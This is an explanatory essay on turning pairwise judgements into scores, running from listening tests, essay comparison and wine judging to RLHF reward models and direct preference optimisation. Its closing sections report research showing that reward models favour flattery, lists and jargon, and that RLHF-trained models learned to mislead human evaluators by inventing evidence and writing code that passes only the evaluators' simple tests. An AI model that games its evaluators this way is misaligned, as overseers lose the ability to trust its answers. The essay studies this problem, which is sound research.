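| Jonas | 97.7% | 50.0% | 73.9% | 2.00 | −1 |
| Karim | 73.9% | 26.1% | 73.9% | 1.28 | 0 |

To get the last two columns, write z(p) for the point on the standard normal curve with a share p of the area below it. If H is how often a listener says "first" when that is right, and F is how often when it is wrong, then

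sensitivity = z(H) − z(F), and cutoff = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2.

For Jonas, z(97.7%) is 2 and z(50%) is 0, which gives a sensitivity of 2 and a cutoff of −1. He and Karim make the same number of mistakes. Jonas hears as well as Ines, so he could match her score by moving his cutoff, but Karim can't improve that way.

Now suppose the experimenter loses her record of the volumes. She knows only how often each listener said "first", which is 50% for Ines, 74% for Jonas and 50% for Karim. Ines and Karim look identical. Jonas may be biased, or he may be a perfect listener in an experiment where the first tone was louder 74% of the time. The calculation requires sorting the trials into two groups, which nobody can do without the volumes.

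Preference data never come with a known right answer. A restaurant that offers diners cake or ice cream can still detect some biases. If the cake wins more often when the waiter serves it first, order matters, as it does in chess, where White has an advantage from moving first. But suppose a diner chooses the cake 74% of the time in either order because he has a weakness for anything covered in chocolate. We could call this a bias or his taste. Changing the serving order can't tell us which it is, because there are no trials in which we know that the ice cream was the better dessert.

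### Comparing school essays

It is less clear whether comparisons of school essays have a right answer. Teachers argue about which of two essays is better as if one teacher could be wrong, but they have no physical measurement to check, as they would with the volume of a sound. Since the 2000s, researchers in England have scored students' work using *comparative judgement*. Judges choose the better of two pieces of work overall, and the same equation, the Bradley–Terry model, turns their choices into scores. According to Research Matters' *Editorial* (2022), schools in England now use commercial versions at scale to assess children's writing, though the method is still not mainstream.

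Alastair Pollitt, who promoted comparative judgement, argued that comparing cancels out a judge's severity. A strict examiner may think two essays are poor and a lenient one may think both are good, but the two examiners can still agree on which is better.

*Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes the project at Goldsmiths, University of London, that turned the idea into a working system. In an early trial, six judges shared 20 paper portfolios of students' work and often had to wait for the one they needed. Their ranking correlated at 0.89 with an earlier ranking of the same portfolios. The team then moved everything online, where 28 judges made 3,416 comparisons among 357 design portfolios from 17 schools, covering about 5% of the possible pairs.

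The software needed so few comparisons because it was adaptive, using earlier results to choose the next pairs. It paired portfolios at random in the first round, then matched those with the same number of wins for three rounds, as in a Swiss-system chess tournament. After that, it looked for pairs whose scores differed by about 0.67, so that the favourite should win two times out of three. The information in a comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the favourite's chance of winning, so it is greatest for an even match. It is still 89% of the maximum at odds of two to one, but almost zero when an excellent portfolio is compared with a terrible one.

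The team reported a reliability of 0.95. This figure estimates how much of the variation in the scores reflects real differences between the portfolios:

reliability = 1 − (typical error in a score / spread of the scores)².

The spread of the scores was about 4.45 times the typical error, and 1 − (1 / 4.45)² is 0.95. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, reported a higher figure, 0.97, for 564 geography essays judged by 23 teachers and examiners.

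### Reliability from random data

These figures were too high. Bramley and Wheadon (2015) simulated the adaptive method in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* and found that it could produce reliabilities above 0.8 even from random data.

Suppose judges compare 16 essays of identical quality by tossing coins, with winners meeting winners and losers meeting losers. After four rounds, one essay has won all its comparisons and another has lost all of them. Under this adaptive pairing, each of the unbeaten essay's opponents was also unbeaten when they met, whereas random pairing would have given it opponents with mixed records. The model therefore counts its lucky wins as victories over strong essays and places it higher on the scale than it would with random pairing. The software then compares it mainly with other essays near the top, and so rarely tests the gap between top and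 bottom. The formula treats the extra spread in scores, which luck produced, as real.

Something similar happened with real essays. *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement* (Vitello and Bramley, 2017) reports a reliability of 0.97 from an adaptive study of English essays. The figure dropped to about 0.8 when judges compared every pair of essays in a subset, and a separate non-adaptive study gave about 0.7.

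Kimbell also reports a more direct check, in which two teams of judges compared the same International Baccalaureate essays on the theory of knowledge. The reliability was 0.95, but the correlation between the two teams' scores was only 0.64. If 95% of the variation had been real and both teams had been looking for the same thing, the correlation should have been about 0.95. Some of the gap may be due to inflated reliability, and some to disagreement about what makes a good essay on that subject. In two studies of mathematics, where there is probably less to disagree about, the correlations between teams were 0.86 and 0.87.

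The company behind the software, Digital Assess, accepted the criticism. Its researchers ran their own simulations and found that the inflation was worst in the first ten rounds or so, and when judges lacked expertise. They recommended leaving a gap of at least 1.5 between the scores of paired items and running at least 15 rounds. Bramley told Kimbell that he thought these settings would remove the inflation. The settings also sacrifice some efficiency, because at a gap of 1.5 the favourite wins 82% of the time and a comparison carries only about 60% as much information as an even match. Bramley asked whether adaptivity was worth having, since random pairs give a secure result and take only a little longer.

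No More Marking, the largest platform, had already stopped investigating an adaptive scheme of its own, according to *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024). The company's guidance, *Reliability*, now calls the usual statistic contentious and recommends also reporting the correlation between two independent groups of judges. From 101 datasets, however, Kinnear, Jones and Davies conclude in *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (2025) that the statistic is a reasonable stand-in for agreement between judges if researchers require at least 0.8, instead of the customary 0.7. They also find that ten comparisons per item are generally enough.

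### Do comparisons beat marks?

In *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* (2018), Benton and Gallacher used 150 essays from an English exam for 16-year-olds. Two groups of examiners had compared the essays, and 17 other examiners had marked them. Benton and Gallacher checked each set of scores against the students' coursework in English Language and their overall results in English Literature.

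| How examiners scored the essays | Minutes per essay | Correlation with coursework | Correlation with Literature result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One marker | 7 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| One marker, adjusted for severity | 7 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Two markers, adjusted for severity | 14 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Comparisons, adaptive pairs | 25 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Comparisons, random pairs | 24 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Average of 17 markers | 119 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

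Comparisons did better than a single marker, but two markers did about as well as the random pairs in much less time. The adaptive scores had a higher reported reliability (0.97 against 0.72) but predicted slightly worse. With only about 125 students, small differences in the table could be due to chance, but a real advantage in reliability of that size should have been visible.

Benton and Gallacher then turned the marks into artificial comparisons. For each pair of essays a judge had compared, they took one marker's marks for both and counted the essay with the higher mark as the winner. These artificial comparisons predicted the other results about as well as the real ones, with correlations of 0.56 and 0.65. So the benefit came from having about 13 judgments on each essay and a model to combine them, not from people judging better when they saw two essays side by side.

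The scores from random pairs correlated at 0.80 with the average mark given by the 17 markers. Noise in the comparisons would have limited the correlation to about 0.85 even if the two methods measured exactly the same thing, so they probably measured much the same thing. The people comparing the essays were experienced markers of the same exam, which makes this agreement less surprising.

Gill (2022), in *The concurrent validity of Comparative Judgement outcomes compared with marks*, looked at judges' individual decisions instead of final scores. In 16 of 20 datasets, the marks on two essays or exam scripts predicted which student did better on other papers more accurately than a judge's choice between them did. The 20 results aren't independent, because several datasets came from the same exam and three of the four exceptions were from one geography paper. Marks also had an advantage because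 the results being predicted were marks too.

Comparison also tends to agree with marking on harder material. RM Compare's *What the latest ACJ research means for real‑world assessment* (2026), written by the company that now sells the Goldsmiths software, describes a University of Bergen study of third-year law exams. Comparison gave most candidates the same grade as marking did, or an adjacent one. But a difference of one grade can matter a good deal to a law student, and the researchers worried that quick decisions on long answers might favour fluent writing over accurate law.

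### Three glasses from one bottle

Nobody can look up whether a wine deserves a gold medal, but an organiser can create a test with a known answer by pouring the same wine more than once. Three glasses from one bottle should get the same medal, whatever the right medal is.

Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, tested for four years whether expert judges rated the same wine consistently. Each year, 65 to 70 judges took part in panels of four. Each panel tasted 30 wines, including three samples poured from a single bottle. The judges gave scores instead of comparing pairs, but either method can be used to test whether judges repeat their judgments. About 10% of the judges kept the three samples within one medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine anything from a bronze to a gold. Judges were more consistent about the wines they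 disliked.

Inconsistent ratings of the same wine are a problem for a competition, because buyers are supposed to learn something about the wine from its medals. They matter less to a drinker at home, who may like a wine more after one mouthful than after another. Averaging the ratings of enough noisy judges can give a useful result, but a panel of four doesn't average out much noise. *Wine stars and bars* also notes that competitions usually just add up the judges' ratings, although some judges are more reliable than others.

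### Five tests

These cases suggest five questions to ask about any set of comparisons:

1. Does an outside criterion settle which item should have won?
2. Does the same judge give the same answer again?
3. Could different judges take over without changing the scores?
4. Do judges agree more as they gain expertise or information?
5. Do the scores predict anything beyond the judgments themselves?

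Only an outside criterion lets us mark an individual answer wrong and separate sensitivity from bias. But somebody has to choose the criterion, and the choice can introduce a convention. If teachers compare two essays by the number of spelling mistakes, they can check the answer in a dictionary, but it might depend on whether the dictionary is American or British. A senior expert's opinion is a weaker substitute. Benton and Gallacher also had marks from the exam's principal examiner, and these predicted the students' other results less well than the average of the 17 ordinary markers did, so a marker who disagreed with the principal examiner was not necessarily wrong.

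Repeating the same comparisons measures a judge's noise but not their bias. If Ines heard the same pairs of tones again, she would repeat 73% of her answers. Jonas would also repeat 73%, despite his bias, while Karim would repeat only 61%. Yet if each of them heard every pair hundreds of times, Karim's most frequent answer would nearly always be correct, while Jonas would still be split evenly whenever the second tone was louder. A judge who always picks the longer essay would repeat every answer, as would a diner who always picks chocolate. Consistent answers therefore show that a judge is responding to something stable, which could be a taste. Inconsistent answers, like those many wine judges gave, are a reason not to trust single verdicts, whether or not the comparison has a right answer.

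Swapping the judges shows whether the scores depend on whose opinions went into them, but only if the new judges might differ from the old ones. Suppose half the examiners in a pool like plain prose and half like ornate prose. If we split the pool at random into two large teams, each team has about the same mixture and the two sets of scores agree closely, even though an examiner who likes plain prose could not replace one who likes ornate prose. Organisers can also make the test easier to pass by removing judges who disagree with the rest. Jones and Inglis (2023) report in *The validity of comparative judgement* that critics find this hard to reconcile with a method that relies on expert judgment.

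Scores may stay the same when new judges replace the old ones because both groups had the same training. Whitehouse (2012), in *Testing the validity of judgements about geography essays*, found that judges mostly described the knowledge in the essays in the language of the mark scheme and the exam's official objectives. This supports a limited version of the strength reading, because an examiner who ignores those standards has misjudged the essay as an answer to that exam. It doesn't show that the essay would count as better under another country's standards. Scores would also stay the same if the new judges shared the old ones' prejudices. Benton and Gallacher quote an earlier study of speaking tests in which candidates' attractiveness and nationality influenced the judges.

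Expertise is better evidence that a comparison has a right answer when judging it takes knowledge. Jones and Inglis describe studies in which research mathematicians and postgraduates who had dropped mathematics at 16 judged the same mathematical work. The postgraduates' judgments were unreliable, and their scores only modestly matched the mathematicians'. Students judging their classmates' work fell between the two groups. We would expect this if the work had a quality that people need mathematics to see. But apprentices in any tradition come to agree with their teachers, and people who reject the tradition may never become experts.

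Giving judges facts about the items, without telling them what anyone else thinks, partly avoids this problem. If readers who preferred an essay change their minds on learning that its main quotation is invented, they had missed something. Learning that a dessert contains gelatine can instead make diners disagree more, because it matters to vegetarians and not to most others. Even when facts bring judges closer to agreement, that doesn't prove there is a right answer. Telling every taster the price of a wine might bring their scores closer together just because they all expect expensive wine to be good.

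Prediction is the easiest of the five tests to over-interpret, because measures of taste can also predict things. McFadden's utilities forecast how many commuters would ride BART, but that doesn't mean anyone ought to ride it. Scores that pass this test contain information about something beyond the judgments, and how much this supports interpreting them as strength depends on what that something is. For example, essay scores predict English Literature results, but other English examiners awarded those results. If all the examiners overrate long words, that shared bias will also make the scores and results agree. A harder test would be to have the students write instructions for assembling a bookcase and check whether strangers can build one by following the high scorers' instructions.

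## Which precedent did reward modelling take over?

The 2017 paper that set the pattern for reward modelling cites statistics, psychology and chess. The mathematics is closest to McFadden's model of commuters, because a reward model calculates a response's score from its text, as McFadden's model calculated an option's utility from its features. Researchers call the reward model's score "quality", "utility" or "reward", sometimes in the same paper. Unlike chess federations and transport economists, developers then train a language model to raise the score.

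### What the papers cite

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained software agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and learns to repeat those that earn more reward. A programmer normally defines the reward, for example as points in the game, but here the agent did not receive that reward. Contractors read a short description of the task and compared pairs of video clips lasting one or two seconds each. A network learned to predict their choices, and the agent learned to maximise the reward the network predicted.

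The paper names three precedents for its equation. The equation follows the Bradley–Terry model, is a special case of the Luce–Shepard choice rule (psychologists' name for Luce's rule when they also credit Roger Shepard), and is "analogous to the famous Elo ranking system developed for chess". A gap in predicted reward between two clips forecasts people's choices, just as a gap in ratings forecasts the results of games. The passage mentions neither Thurstone nor McFadden.

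The comparison with chess suited many of these experiments because the tasks had an outside criterion, the true reward. The agent didn't know it, but the researchers did, so they could check whether a contractor had picked the better clip. They also ran versions with an artificial judge that always picked the clip with more reward. For a few new tasks, such as teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip, they had no such reward and could only watch the result.

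"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" treats some disagreement as error. Its equation assumes that people answer at random 10% of the time, however far apart the two clips' scores are, so the predicted probability that someone prefers the higher-scoring clip never exceeds 95%. In Elo's formula, the stronger player's expected score approaches 100% as the rating gap grows.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to text. About 5,000 comparisons were enough to teach a model to continue a passage in a cheerful or descriptive style. Summarising took 60,000, and the models mostly copied whole sentences from the original. Annotators liked these summaries, but the researchers suspected that the annotators were relying on simple rules of thumb.

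Three influential later papers use the same equation but do not list Bradley and Terry, Luce, Elo or McFadden in their references. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) traces the equation to "learning to rank", a family of methods for ordering search results. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses it to train InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes its use at Anthropic. The omission probably just means the equation had become standard, since all three cite the 2017 paper or work that followed it.

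Papers on reward models kept Elo's name without citing him. Bai and colleagues rated whole language models on Elo's scale and individual responses on the reward model's scale. They converted between the two at the same rate as for chess, 174 Elo points to one point on the reward model's scale, and wrote that "win fractions, Elo scores and PM scores are interchangeable", where PM (preference model) is their term for a reward model. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), which describes DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, calls its reward models "Bradley-Terry (Elo) models" and cites Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper.

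In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) brought back the Bradley–Terry model by name, along with the Plackett–Luce model. Plackett–Luce extends Luce's rule to rankings by assuming that a person picks the best item, then the best of those remaining, and so on.

The economists appear mostly in later work. Fang and colleagues connect the Plackett–Luce model to McFadden's random utility models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that fitting a reward model is the same as fitting a binary logit, the two-option version of McFadden's formula. But the 2017 paper doesn't present McFadden's model as a source.

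### Quality, utility and reward

Stiennon and colleagues trained a network to predict the log-odds that a summary is "the better one, as judged by our labelers". That phrase sounds partly like a fact about the summary and partly like a fact about the annotators, so the researchers' response to disagreement is more informative. In the earlier project by Ziegler and colleagues, annotators had approved of summaries that the researchers thought were poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore gave their annotators detailed instructions, answered their questions in a chat room and monitored how often they agreed with the researchers. The annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

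This is how one trains examiners. An economist forecasting train ridership wouldn't coach commuters until they agreed with the economist about buses.

Bai and colleagues' method was closer to a consumer survey. They let annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant and didn't remove people for disagreeing. Annotators agreed with the company's researchers only about 63% of the time. Bai's team mostly accepted this disagreement, while the other team treated disagreement as a fault to correct, but both put the choices through the same equation.

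Recent work hasn't settled on a vocabulary either. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, says the reward model evaluates the "quality" of an output. *From Approximation to Emergence* assumes a "latent reward or utility", while *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* refers to a "latent utility model". The survey adds that the network approximates people's preferences, "not the ground-truth reward, which is unobserved".

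*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) combines the two traditions. It derives its method from random utility theory but calls a response's partly random value a "quality score" instead of a utility.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, study generative reward models, which write a critique of two responses before choosing between them. They call the human's choice the "ground truth" the model has to match. They compare the model's critiques with human ones and find that 20–30% of its correct choices come with flawed critiques. Their comparison assumes that a choice can be right for the wrong reasons, so it goes further towards the strength reading than Elo or Thurstone did.

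*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives the Bradley–Terry equation from assumptions about how annotators choose between two responses. Each response has an "oracle" utility that is the same for every annotator. Each annotator adds a personal amount to each response's utility, which the paper calls a bias, and picks the response with the higher total. The Bradley–Terry equation follows if the difference between an annotator's biases for the two responses has a logistic distribution across annotators. The word used for the personal amount can decide whether the same mathematics appears to support reading the scores as strength or as taste.

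Suppose response A has a utility of 1.1 and response B has 0.3, and an annotator called Lena adds nothing to A and 1 to B. Her totals are 1.1 and 1.3, so she chooses B. Sun and colleagues would say that bias led her to choose the worse response. McFadden's model has the same two parts, but he would say that Lena prefers B for reasons the researcher hasn't recorded. Her choice and the fitted score are the same in both accounts.

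### The training loss for one pair

To train a reward model, developers need a measure of how badly its scores predict the annotators' choices. They call this measure the loss. For one comparison it is

loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)),

where r is the network's score for a response, log is the natural logarithm and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic curve.

Suppose the prompt is "Why is the sky blue?" The network scores response A at 1.1 and response B at 0.3, and an annotator prefers A.

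1. Subtract the loser's score from the winner's: 1.1 − 0.3 = 0.8.
2. Turn the gap into a probability: σ(0.8) = 0.69. The network gave A a 69% chance of winning.
3. Take the negative logarithm: −log 0.69 = 0.37.
4. Find how the loss changes with each score. A small rise in A's score lowers the loss by 0.31 times the rise, and a small fall in B's score does the same. The 0.31 is 1 − 0.69, the actual result minus the expected one.

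If the annotator had preferred B, the loss would have been 1.17, and the gradient on the score difference would have had the opposite sign and a magnitude of 0.69. Training therefore changes the scores more when the annotator's choice had a lower predicted probability.

Actual minus expected score also appears in Elo's update rule. A chess federation multiplies it by K to adjust the two players' ratings. A reward model stores no rating for A or B, so the training program changes the network's weights instead.

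A network with two weights shows what difference this makes. Suppose it adds 0.5 for each concrete example in a response and 0.1 for each hundred words. Response A has two examples and 100 words, so it scores 1.1. Response B has no examples and 300 words, so it scores 0.3. After the annotator prefers A, a small training step might raise the weight on examples to 0.56 and lower the weight on length to 0.04. The network now gives A a 74% chance of beating B. The same step also changes the score of a 400-word answer to a tax question that no annotator has read. That answer has no examples, so its score falls from 0.40 to 0.16.

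This toy network is McFadden's conditional logit with examples and length in place of minutes and dollars. A real reward model has billions of weights instead of two and learns which features of the text to use. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the training objective is still maximum likelihood, the method Zermelo used for chess tournaments.

Ouyang and colleagues gathered comparisons faster by asking annotators to rank four to nine responses at a time. A ranking of four contains six paired comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. When the researchers shuffled the pairs from all the rankings together, the network overfitted, learning the particular examples too closely. The formula treats each comparison as a separate piece of evidence, but 36 comparisons from one ranking carry much less information than 36 independent ones. The researchers solved the problem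 by processing all the pairs from one ranking together.

The loss doesn't fix a zero point, so each team chose one. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that human-written reference summaries averaged zero, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with responses their annotators had written. Christiano and colleagues set the spread of the scores as well as the average. These choices are conventions, like Elo's decision to put a strong club player at 2000.

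### Direct preference optimisation

Developers usually train the language model to maximise its average score minus the penalty for drifting from its starting point. For each response, the penalty is

β × log(p(response) / p₀(response)),

where p is the probability that the trained model gives the response, p₀ is the starting model's probability and β sets how much drift costs. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that this makes a separate reward model unnecessary. The best possible language model under this objective gives each response a probability of

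p(response) = p₀(response) × e^(r / β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to one. Solving for the score gives

r = β × log(p(response) / p₀(response)) + β × log Z.

Z is awkward to calculate because it involves every possible response. But it's the same for all responses to one prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between scores, so it cancels. The chance that A beats B becomes

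σ(β × log(p(A) / p₀(A)) − β × log(p(B) / p₀(B))).

Developers can put this probability into the ordinary loss and train the language model directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). A response's score is then how much more likely the model has become to produce it, measured on a logarithmic scale.

With β at 0.1, the odds of A against B have to rise 59,049-fold before the formula gives A a 75% chance of winning. Probabilities multiply along a text, so if A has 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) and B's probability doesn't change, making each of A's tokens about 12% more likely is enough.

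Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, this form can represent any set of scores the Bradley–Terry model could produce, apart from an arbitrary constant added to all of a prompt's scores. In their experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as the usual two-stage method at sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) recommends DPO as simpler to implement and more stable.

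DPO removes the separate reward model without changing what the comparisons mean. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* makes this point about disagreement between annotators, saying that DPO replaces the reward model but "not with a theory of whose preferences count".

### Players with one game each

Language models do have something like chess ratings. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors compare responses from two models. Sun and colleagues report that visitors had made more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, so each model had taken part in over 26,000 on average. Each model has its own rating, and nobody needs to predict it from the model's features.

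The data for a reward model are very different.

| | Chess player | Way of getting to work | Response to a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons per item | Many games | Many commuters' choices | Often one |
| Source of the score | The player's own results | Measured attributes, such as time and cost | The text, through a network |
| Score for a new item | Only after some games | Yes, from its attributes | Yes, for any text |
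| Reasons for the score | Not given | Visible in the weights | Hard to extract from the network |

Sun and colleagues point out that N responses usually supply only N/2 comparisons, because each response is compared with only one other, once. Estimating a separate score for each of N items from random pairings takes a number of comparisons that grows at least as fast as N log N. With only N/2, the older methods would fail. A response that won its only comparison would need an infinite score, like an unbeaten player in Zermelo's tournament, and no chain of comparisons would connect one pair to the next. In the rankings that Ouyang and colleagues collected, each response has between three and eight comparisons, but all the comparisons for a given response come from one annotator and one prompt, so different prompts remain unconnected.

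The network avoids this problem by giving similar texts similar scores. Statisticians had done the same for sport, predicting a new team's strength from facts such as its funding. In 1973, A. Springall made the Bradley–Terry score a weighted sum of such features. Fang and colleagues describe a general model in which each item's score combines a merit of its own with a part that depends on its features, and a reward model keeps only the feature-based part.

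This changes what a probability means. If Anna has a 75% chance of beating Boris, they can play 100 games to check. When a reward model gives response A a 75% chance of beating response B, we usually have only one annotator's choice to compare with it, so the figure can be right only on average, over many pairs with similar score gaps. Bai and colleagues checked this much as Elo checked his ratings on the Milwaukee games. They grouped held-out comparisons by score gap and counted how often the higher-scoring response won. The forecasts were very accurate for a model trained only on helpfulness, and slightly too cautious for one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

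Sun and colleagues also prove that, with enough comparisons, a suitable network recovers the true differences between scores. They assume that true scores exist and that these scores vary smoothly with the list of numbers that represents the text. Their proof therefore shows that the method can find a common utility if there is one, but it isn't evidence that a common utility exists.

The same caution applies to their proposal that annotators compare responses to different prompts. They argue that the theory allows this and that it should make annotators' answers more reliable, because the gaps between responses would be larger on average. Such comparisons would also connect the separate zeros. But their argument assumes that a poem and an answer to a tax question already have utilities on one scale. An annotator might reasonably ask what purpose to judge them by before saying which is better.

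A chess federation also keeps collecting results, so an inflated rating soon falls. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward model trained once on a fixed set of comparisons may be unable to correct its errors this way. Bai and colleagues partly restored this ability by collecting comparisons of their newest models' responses and retraining roughly every week. Annotators preferred the resulting models, even in a test that kept the total amount of data the same.

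Another advantage of McFadden's weights was that anyone could use them to see how much commuters would pay to save an hour and judge whether that amount was plausible. A reward model doesn't show how much each feature of a response adds to its score, so a developer can't easily see that it has been rewarding length.

### Rating, forecasting and training

A chess federation uses scores to describe and pair players, and an economist uses them to forecast what people will choose. Neither use requires anyone to produce an item with the highest possible score. In training a language model, that is the goal, so the score has to meet several new requirements.

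The first is accuracy on responses that don't exist yet. McFadden's model had to score one railway, which differed from cars and buses in ways he had measured, and many of his errors about individual commuters cancelled out. A language model in training produces many new responses and moves towards whichever score best, including any that the reward model overrates, so the errors don't cancel.

Training also uses the distances between scores in a new way. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order. That is enough if a developer generates ten responses and keeps the one with the highest score. But the usual training method weighs the score against the penalty for drift, so the result also depends on the size of the gaps between scores.

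Suppose A and B are the only two responses, the starting model is equally likely to give either, A scores 1 point higher, and β is 0.5. By the formula behind DPO, the optimal trained model gives A at odds of e² to 1, or 88% of the time. If the annotators had been less consistent, the gap might have been 0.5, and the trained model would give A only 73% of the time. The smaller gap would be right for forecasting what those annotators will choose, but in training it makes the model give the worse answer more than twice as often, although neither answer has changed. A developer could compensate with a lower β, but β is normally the same for every prompt, and annotators may be less consistent about poems than about arithmetic.

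Distances matter even without a penalty, because training raises the average score. Suppose one model's responses all score 1, while another's score 8 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise. The second model has the higher average, 1.6, but people would prefer its response to the first model's only 41% of the time. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) shows that raising the average score and winning more comparisons can conflict even when the Bradley–Terry model describes people's preferences perfectly. The model's equation converts a gap in scores into a win rate, but it gives no reason to count a gap of 8 as worth eight times a gap of 1, as an average does.

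Bai and colleagues acknowledged that there was "no good reason" to use the score itself as the reward, and said they did so for simplicity, as earlier work had. They expected that punishing bad responses more heavily might work better. Elo never had to decide whether a 200-point gain was worth the same to a beginner as to a master, because nobody was adding up the ratings.

A third demand is to tell a developer whether a response is good enough to show to a user. Comparisons can't show this, since the better of two responses may still be bad. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* calls the missing cutoff a "trusted acceptance threshold" and tries to supply it by having people also label responses as good, normal or bad. The extra labels changed the method's average result on four benchmarks by less than a percentage point, up or down. But the benchmarks mainly test whether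 a reward model picks the better response, so their results would hardly reflect an improved threshold.

Sparrow's developers had a neater solution, which was to let annotators reject all the responses. Training then treated those responses as having lost to an imaginary response with a score of zero. A marketing survey does much the same when it lets people say that they would buy none of the products. Zero then has a meaning, although a stricter group of annotators would set it at a different level of quality.

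DPO and the usual training method don't need scores for different prompts to share a zero point. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same constant to the scores of every response to one prompt does not change the best trained model. A shared zero point matters only when someone judges a response on its own or compares scores across prompts.

Finally, a higher score has to be worth having. A chess player raises their rating by winning games, which is the aim of chess. McFadden didn't have to recommend driving to forecast that people would drive. Product design comes closer to reward modelling, because a company may use conjoint analysis to find the coffee that most people will choose and then make it. But the company chooses among a few attributes, and sales will show whether it was right. AI developers can run a similar check by asking people to compare the trained model's responses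 with the old model's, as Bai and colleagues did. This shows whether people prefer the new responses. That is enough for the coffee company, but a developer whose model answers tax questions also needs to know whether the answers are correct.

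## Where does the comparison with strength fail for language-model responses?

A chess player can win by checkmate whatever the spectators think of the play. But when two language-model answers to a tax question are compared, an annotator picks the winner, so anything that sways the annotator affects the score, whether or not it makes the answer more accurate.

Suppose answer A is correct and short, while answer B is wrong, long and confident. Accuracy adds 1 unit to A's score, and length and confidence add 1.5 units to B's. B then leads by 0.5 and wins 62% of comparisons. Another thousand annotators would make the 62% estimate more precise but wouldn't move it towards A. A bias that annotators share becomes part of the score, much as black paint made cylinders feel heavier.

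### Length, lists, jargon and flattery

Long answers often contain more information, so a preference for them needn't be a bias. To measure the effect of length itself, a researcher has to change the length without changing the content. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effects of length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness in this way. For each feature, a language model rewrote answers to 100 questions to exaggerate that feature, then rewrote the results to remove the exaggeration, so both versions in a pair were rewrites. Three people judged each pair by majority vote. Four reward models and three general-purpose language models judged the same kinds of pairs.

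The reward models chose the version with lists 89.5% of the time and the padded version 60.1% of the time. People liked the lists too, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. They disagreed with the majority more than half the time on jargon and vagueness. The general-purpose models chose the flattering version in roughly 75–85% of pairs, while people split about evenly.

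Some of the distortion therefore comes from the reward model and not from the people it imitates. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of two responses contained a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. A reward model can learn a preference like this and apply it where people wouldn't. Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with being chosen by a human and at +0.36 with being chosen by a reward model.

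The preference for longer responses varies with the judge and the language. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) finds that this preference was 11.3 points stronger in GPT-4o-mini than in people, but slightly weaker in two smaller models than in people. People judging relevance in Hindi chose the longer response 85.6% of the time. The automated judges also favoured whichever response came first. When they compared overall quality in both orders, they chose the first position both times in 16% of cases and the second both times in 5%. Showing each pair in both orders cancels this bias, much as alternating colours does in chess. Length bias is harder to remove because a response has the same length in either position.

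Judges can also give too little weight to factual errors. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers, and those with factual errors ranked above those that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

### When training makes wrong answers more convincing

If annotators sometimes approve wrong answers, training on their approval might teach a model to produce wrong answers of the kind they approve. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two tasks where they knew the right answers. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

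In the first task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide whether the chosen answer was right. In the second task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with experience of Python had ten minutes to test it. The researchers compared each model before and after training.

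| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions; reward model trained on public votes between chatbots | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions; reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs; reward for passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

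Accuracy barely changed in any of the three. The model trained on question answering got better at inventing evidence and arguing consistently for the wrong choice. The model trained on programming wrote tangled, hard-to-read code, so the students relied on a few simple tests, which the code often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed 27% of the full set of tests and the original model's passed 58%, yet only the trained model's program passed every test the students wrote.

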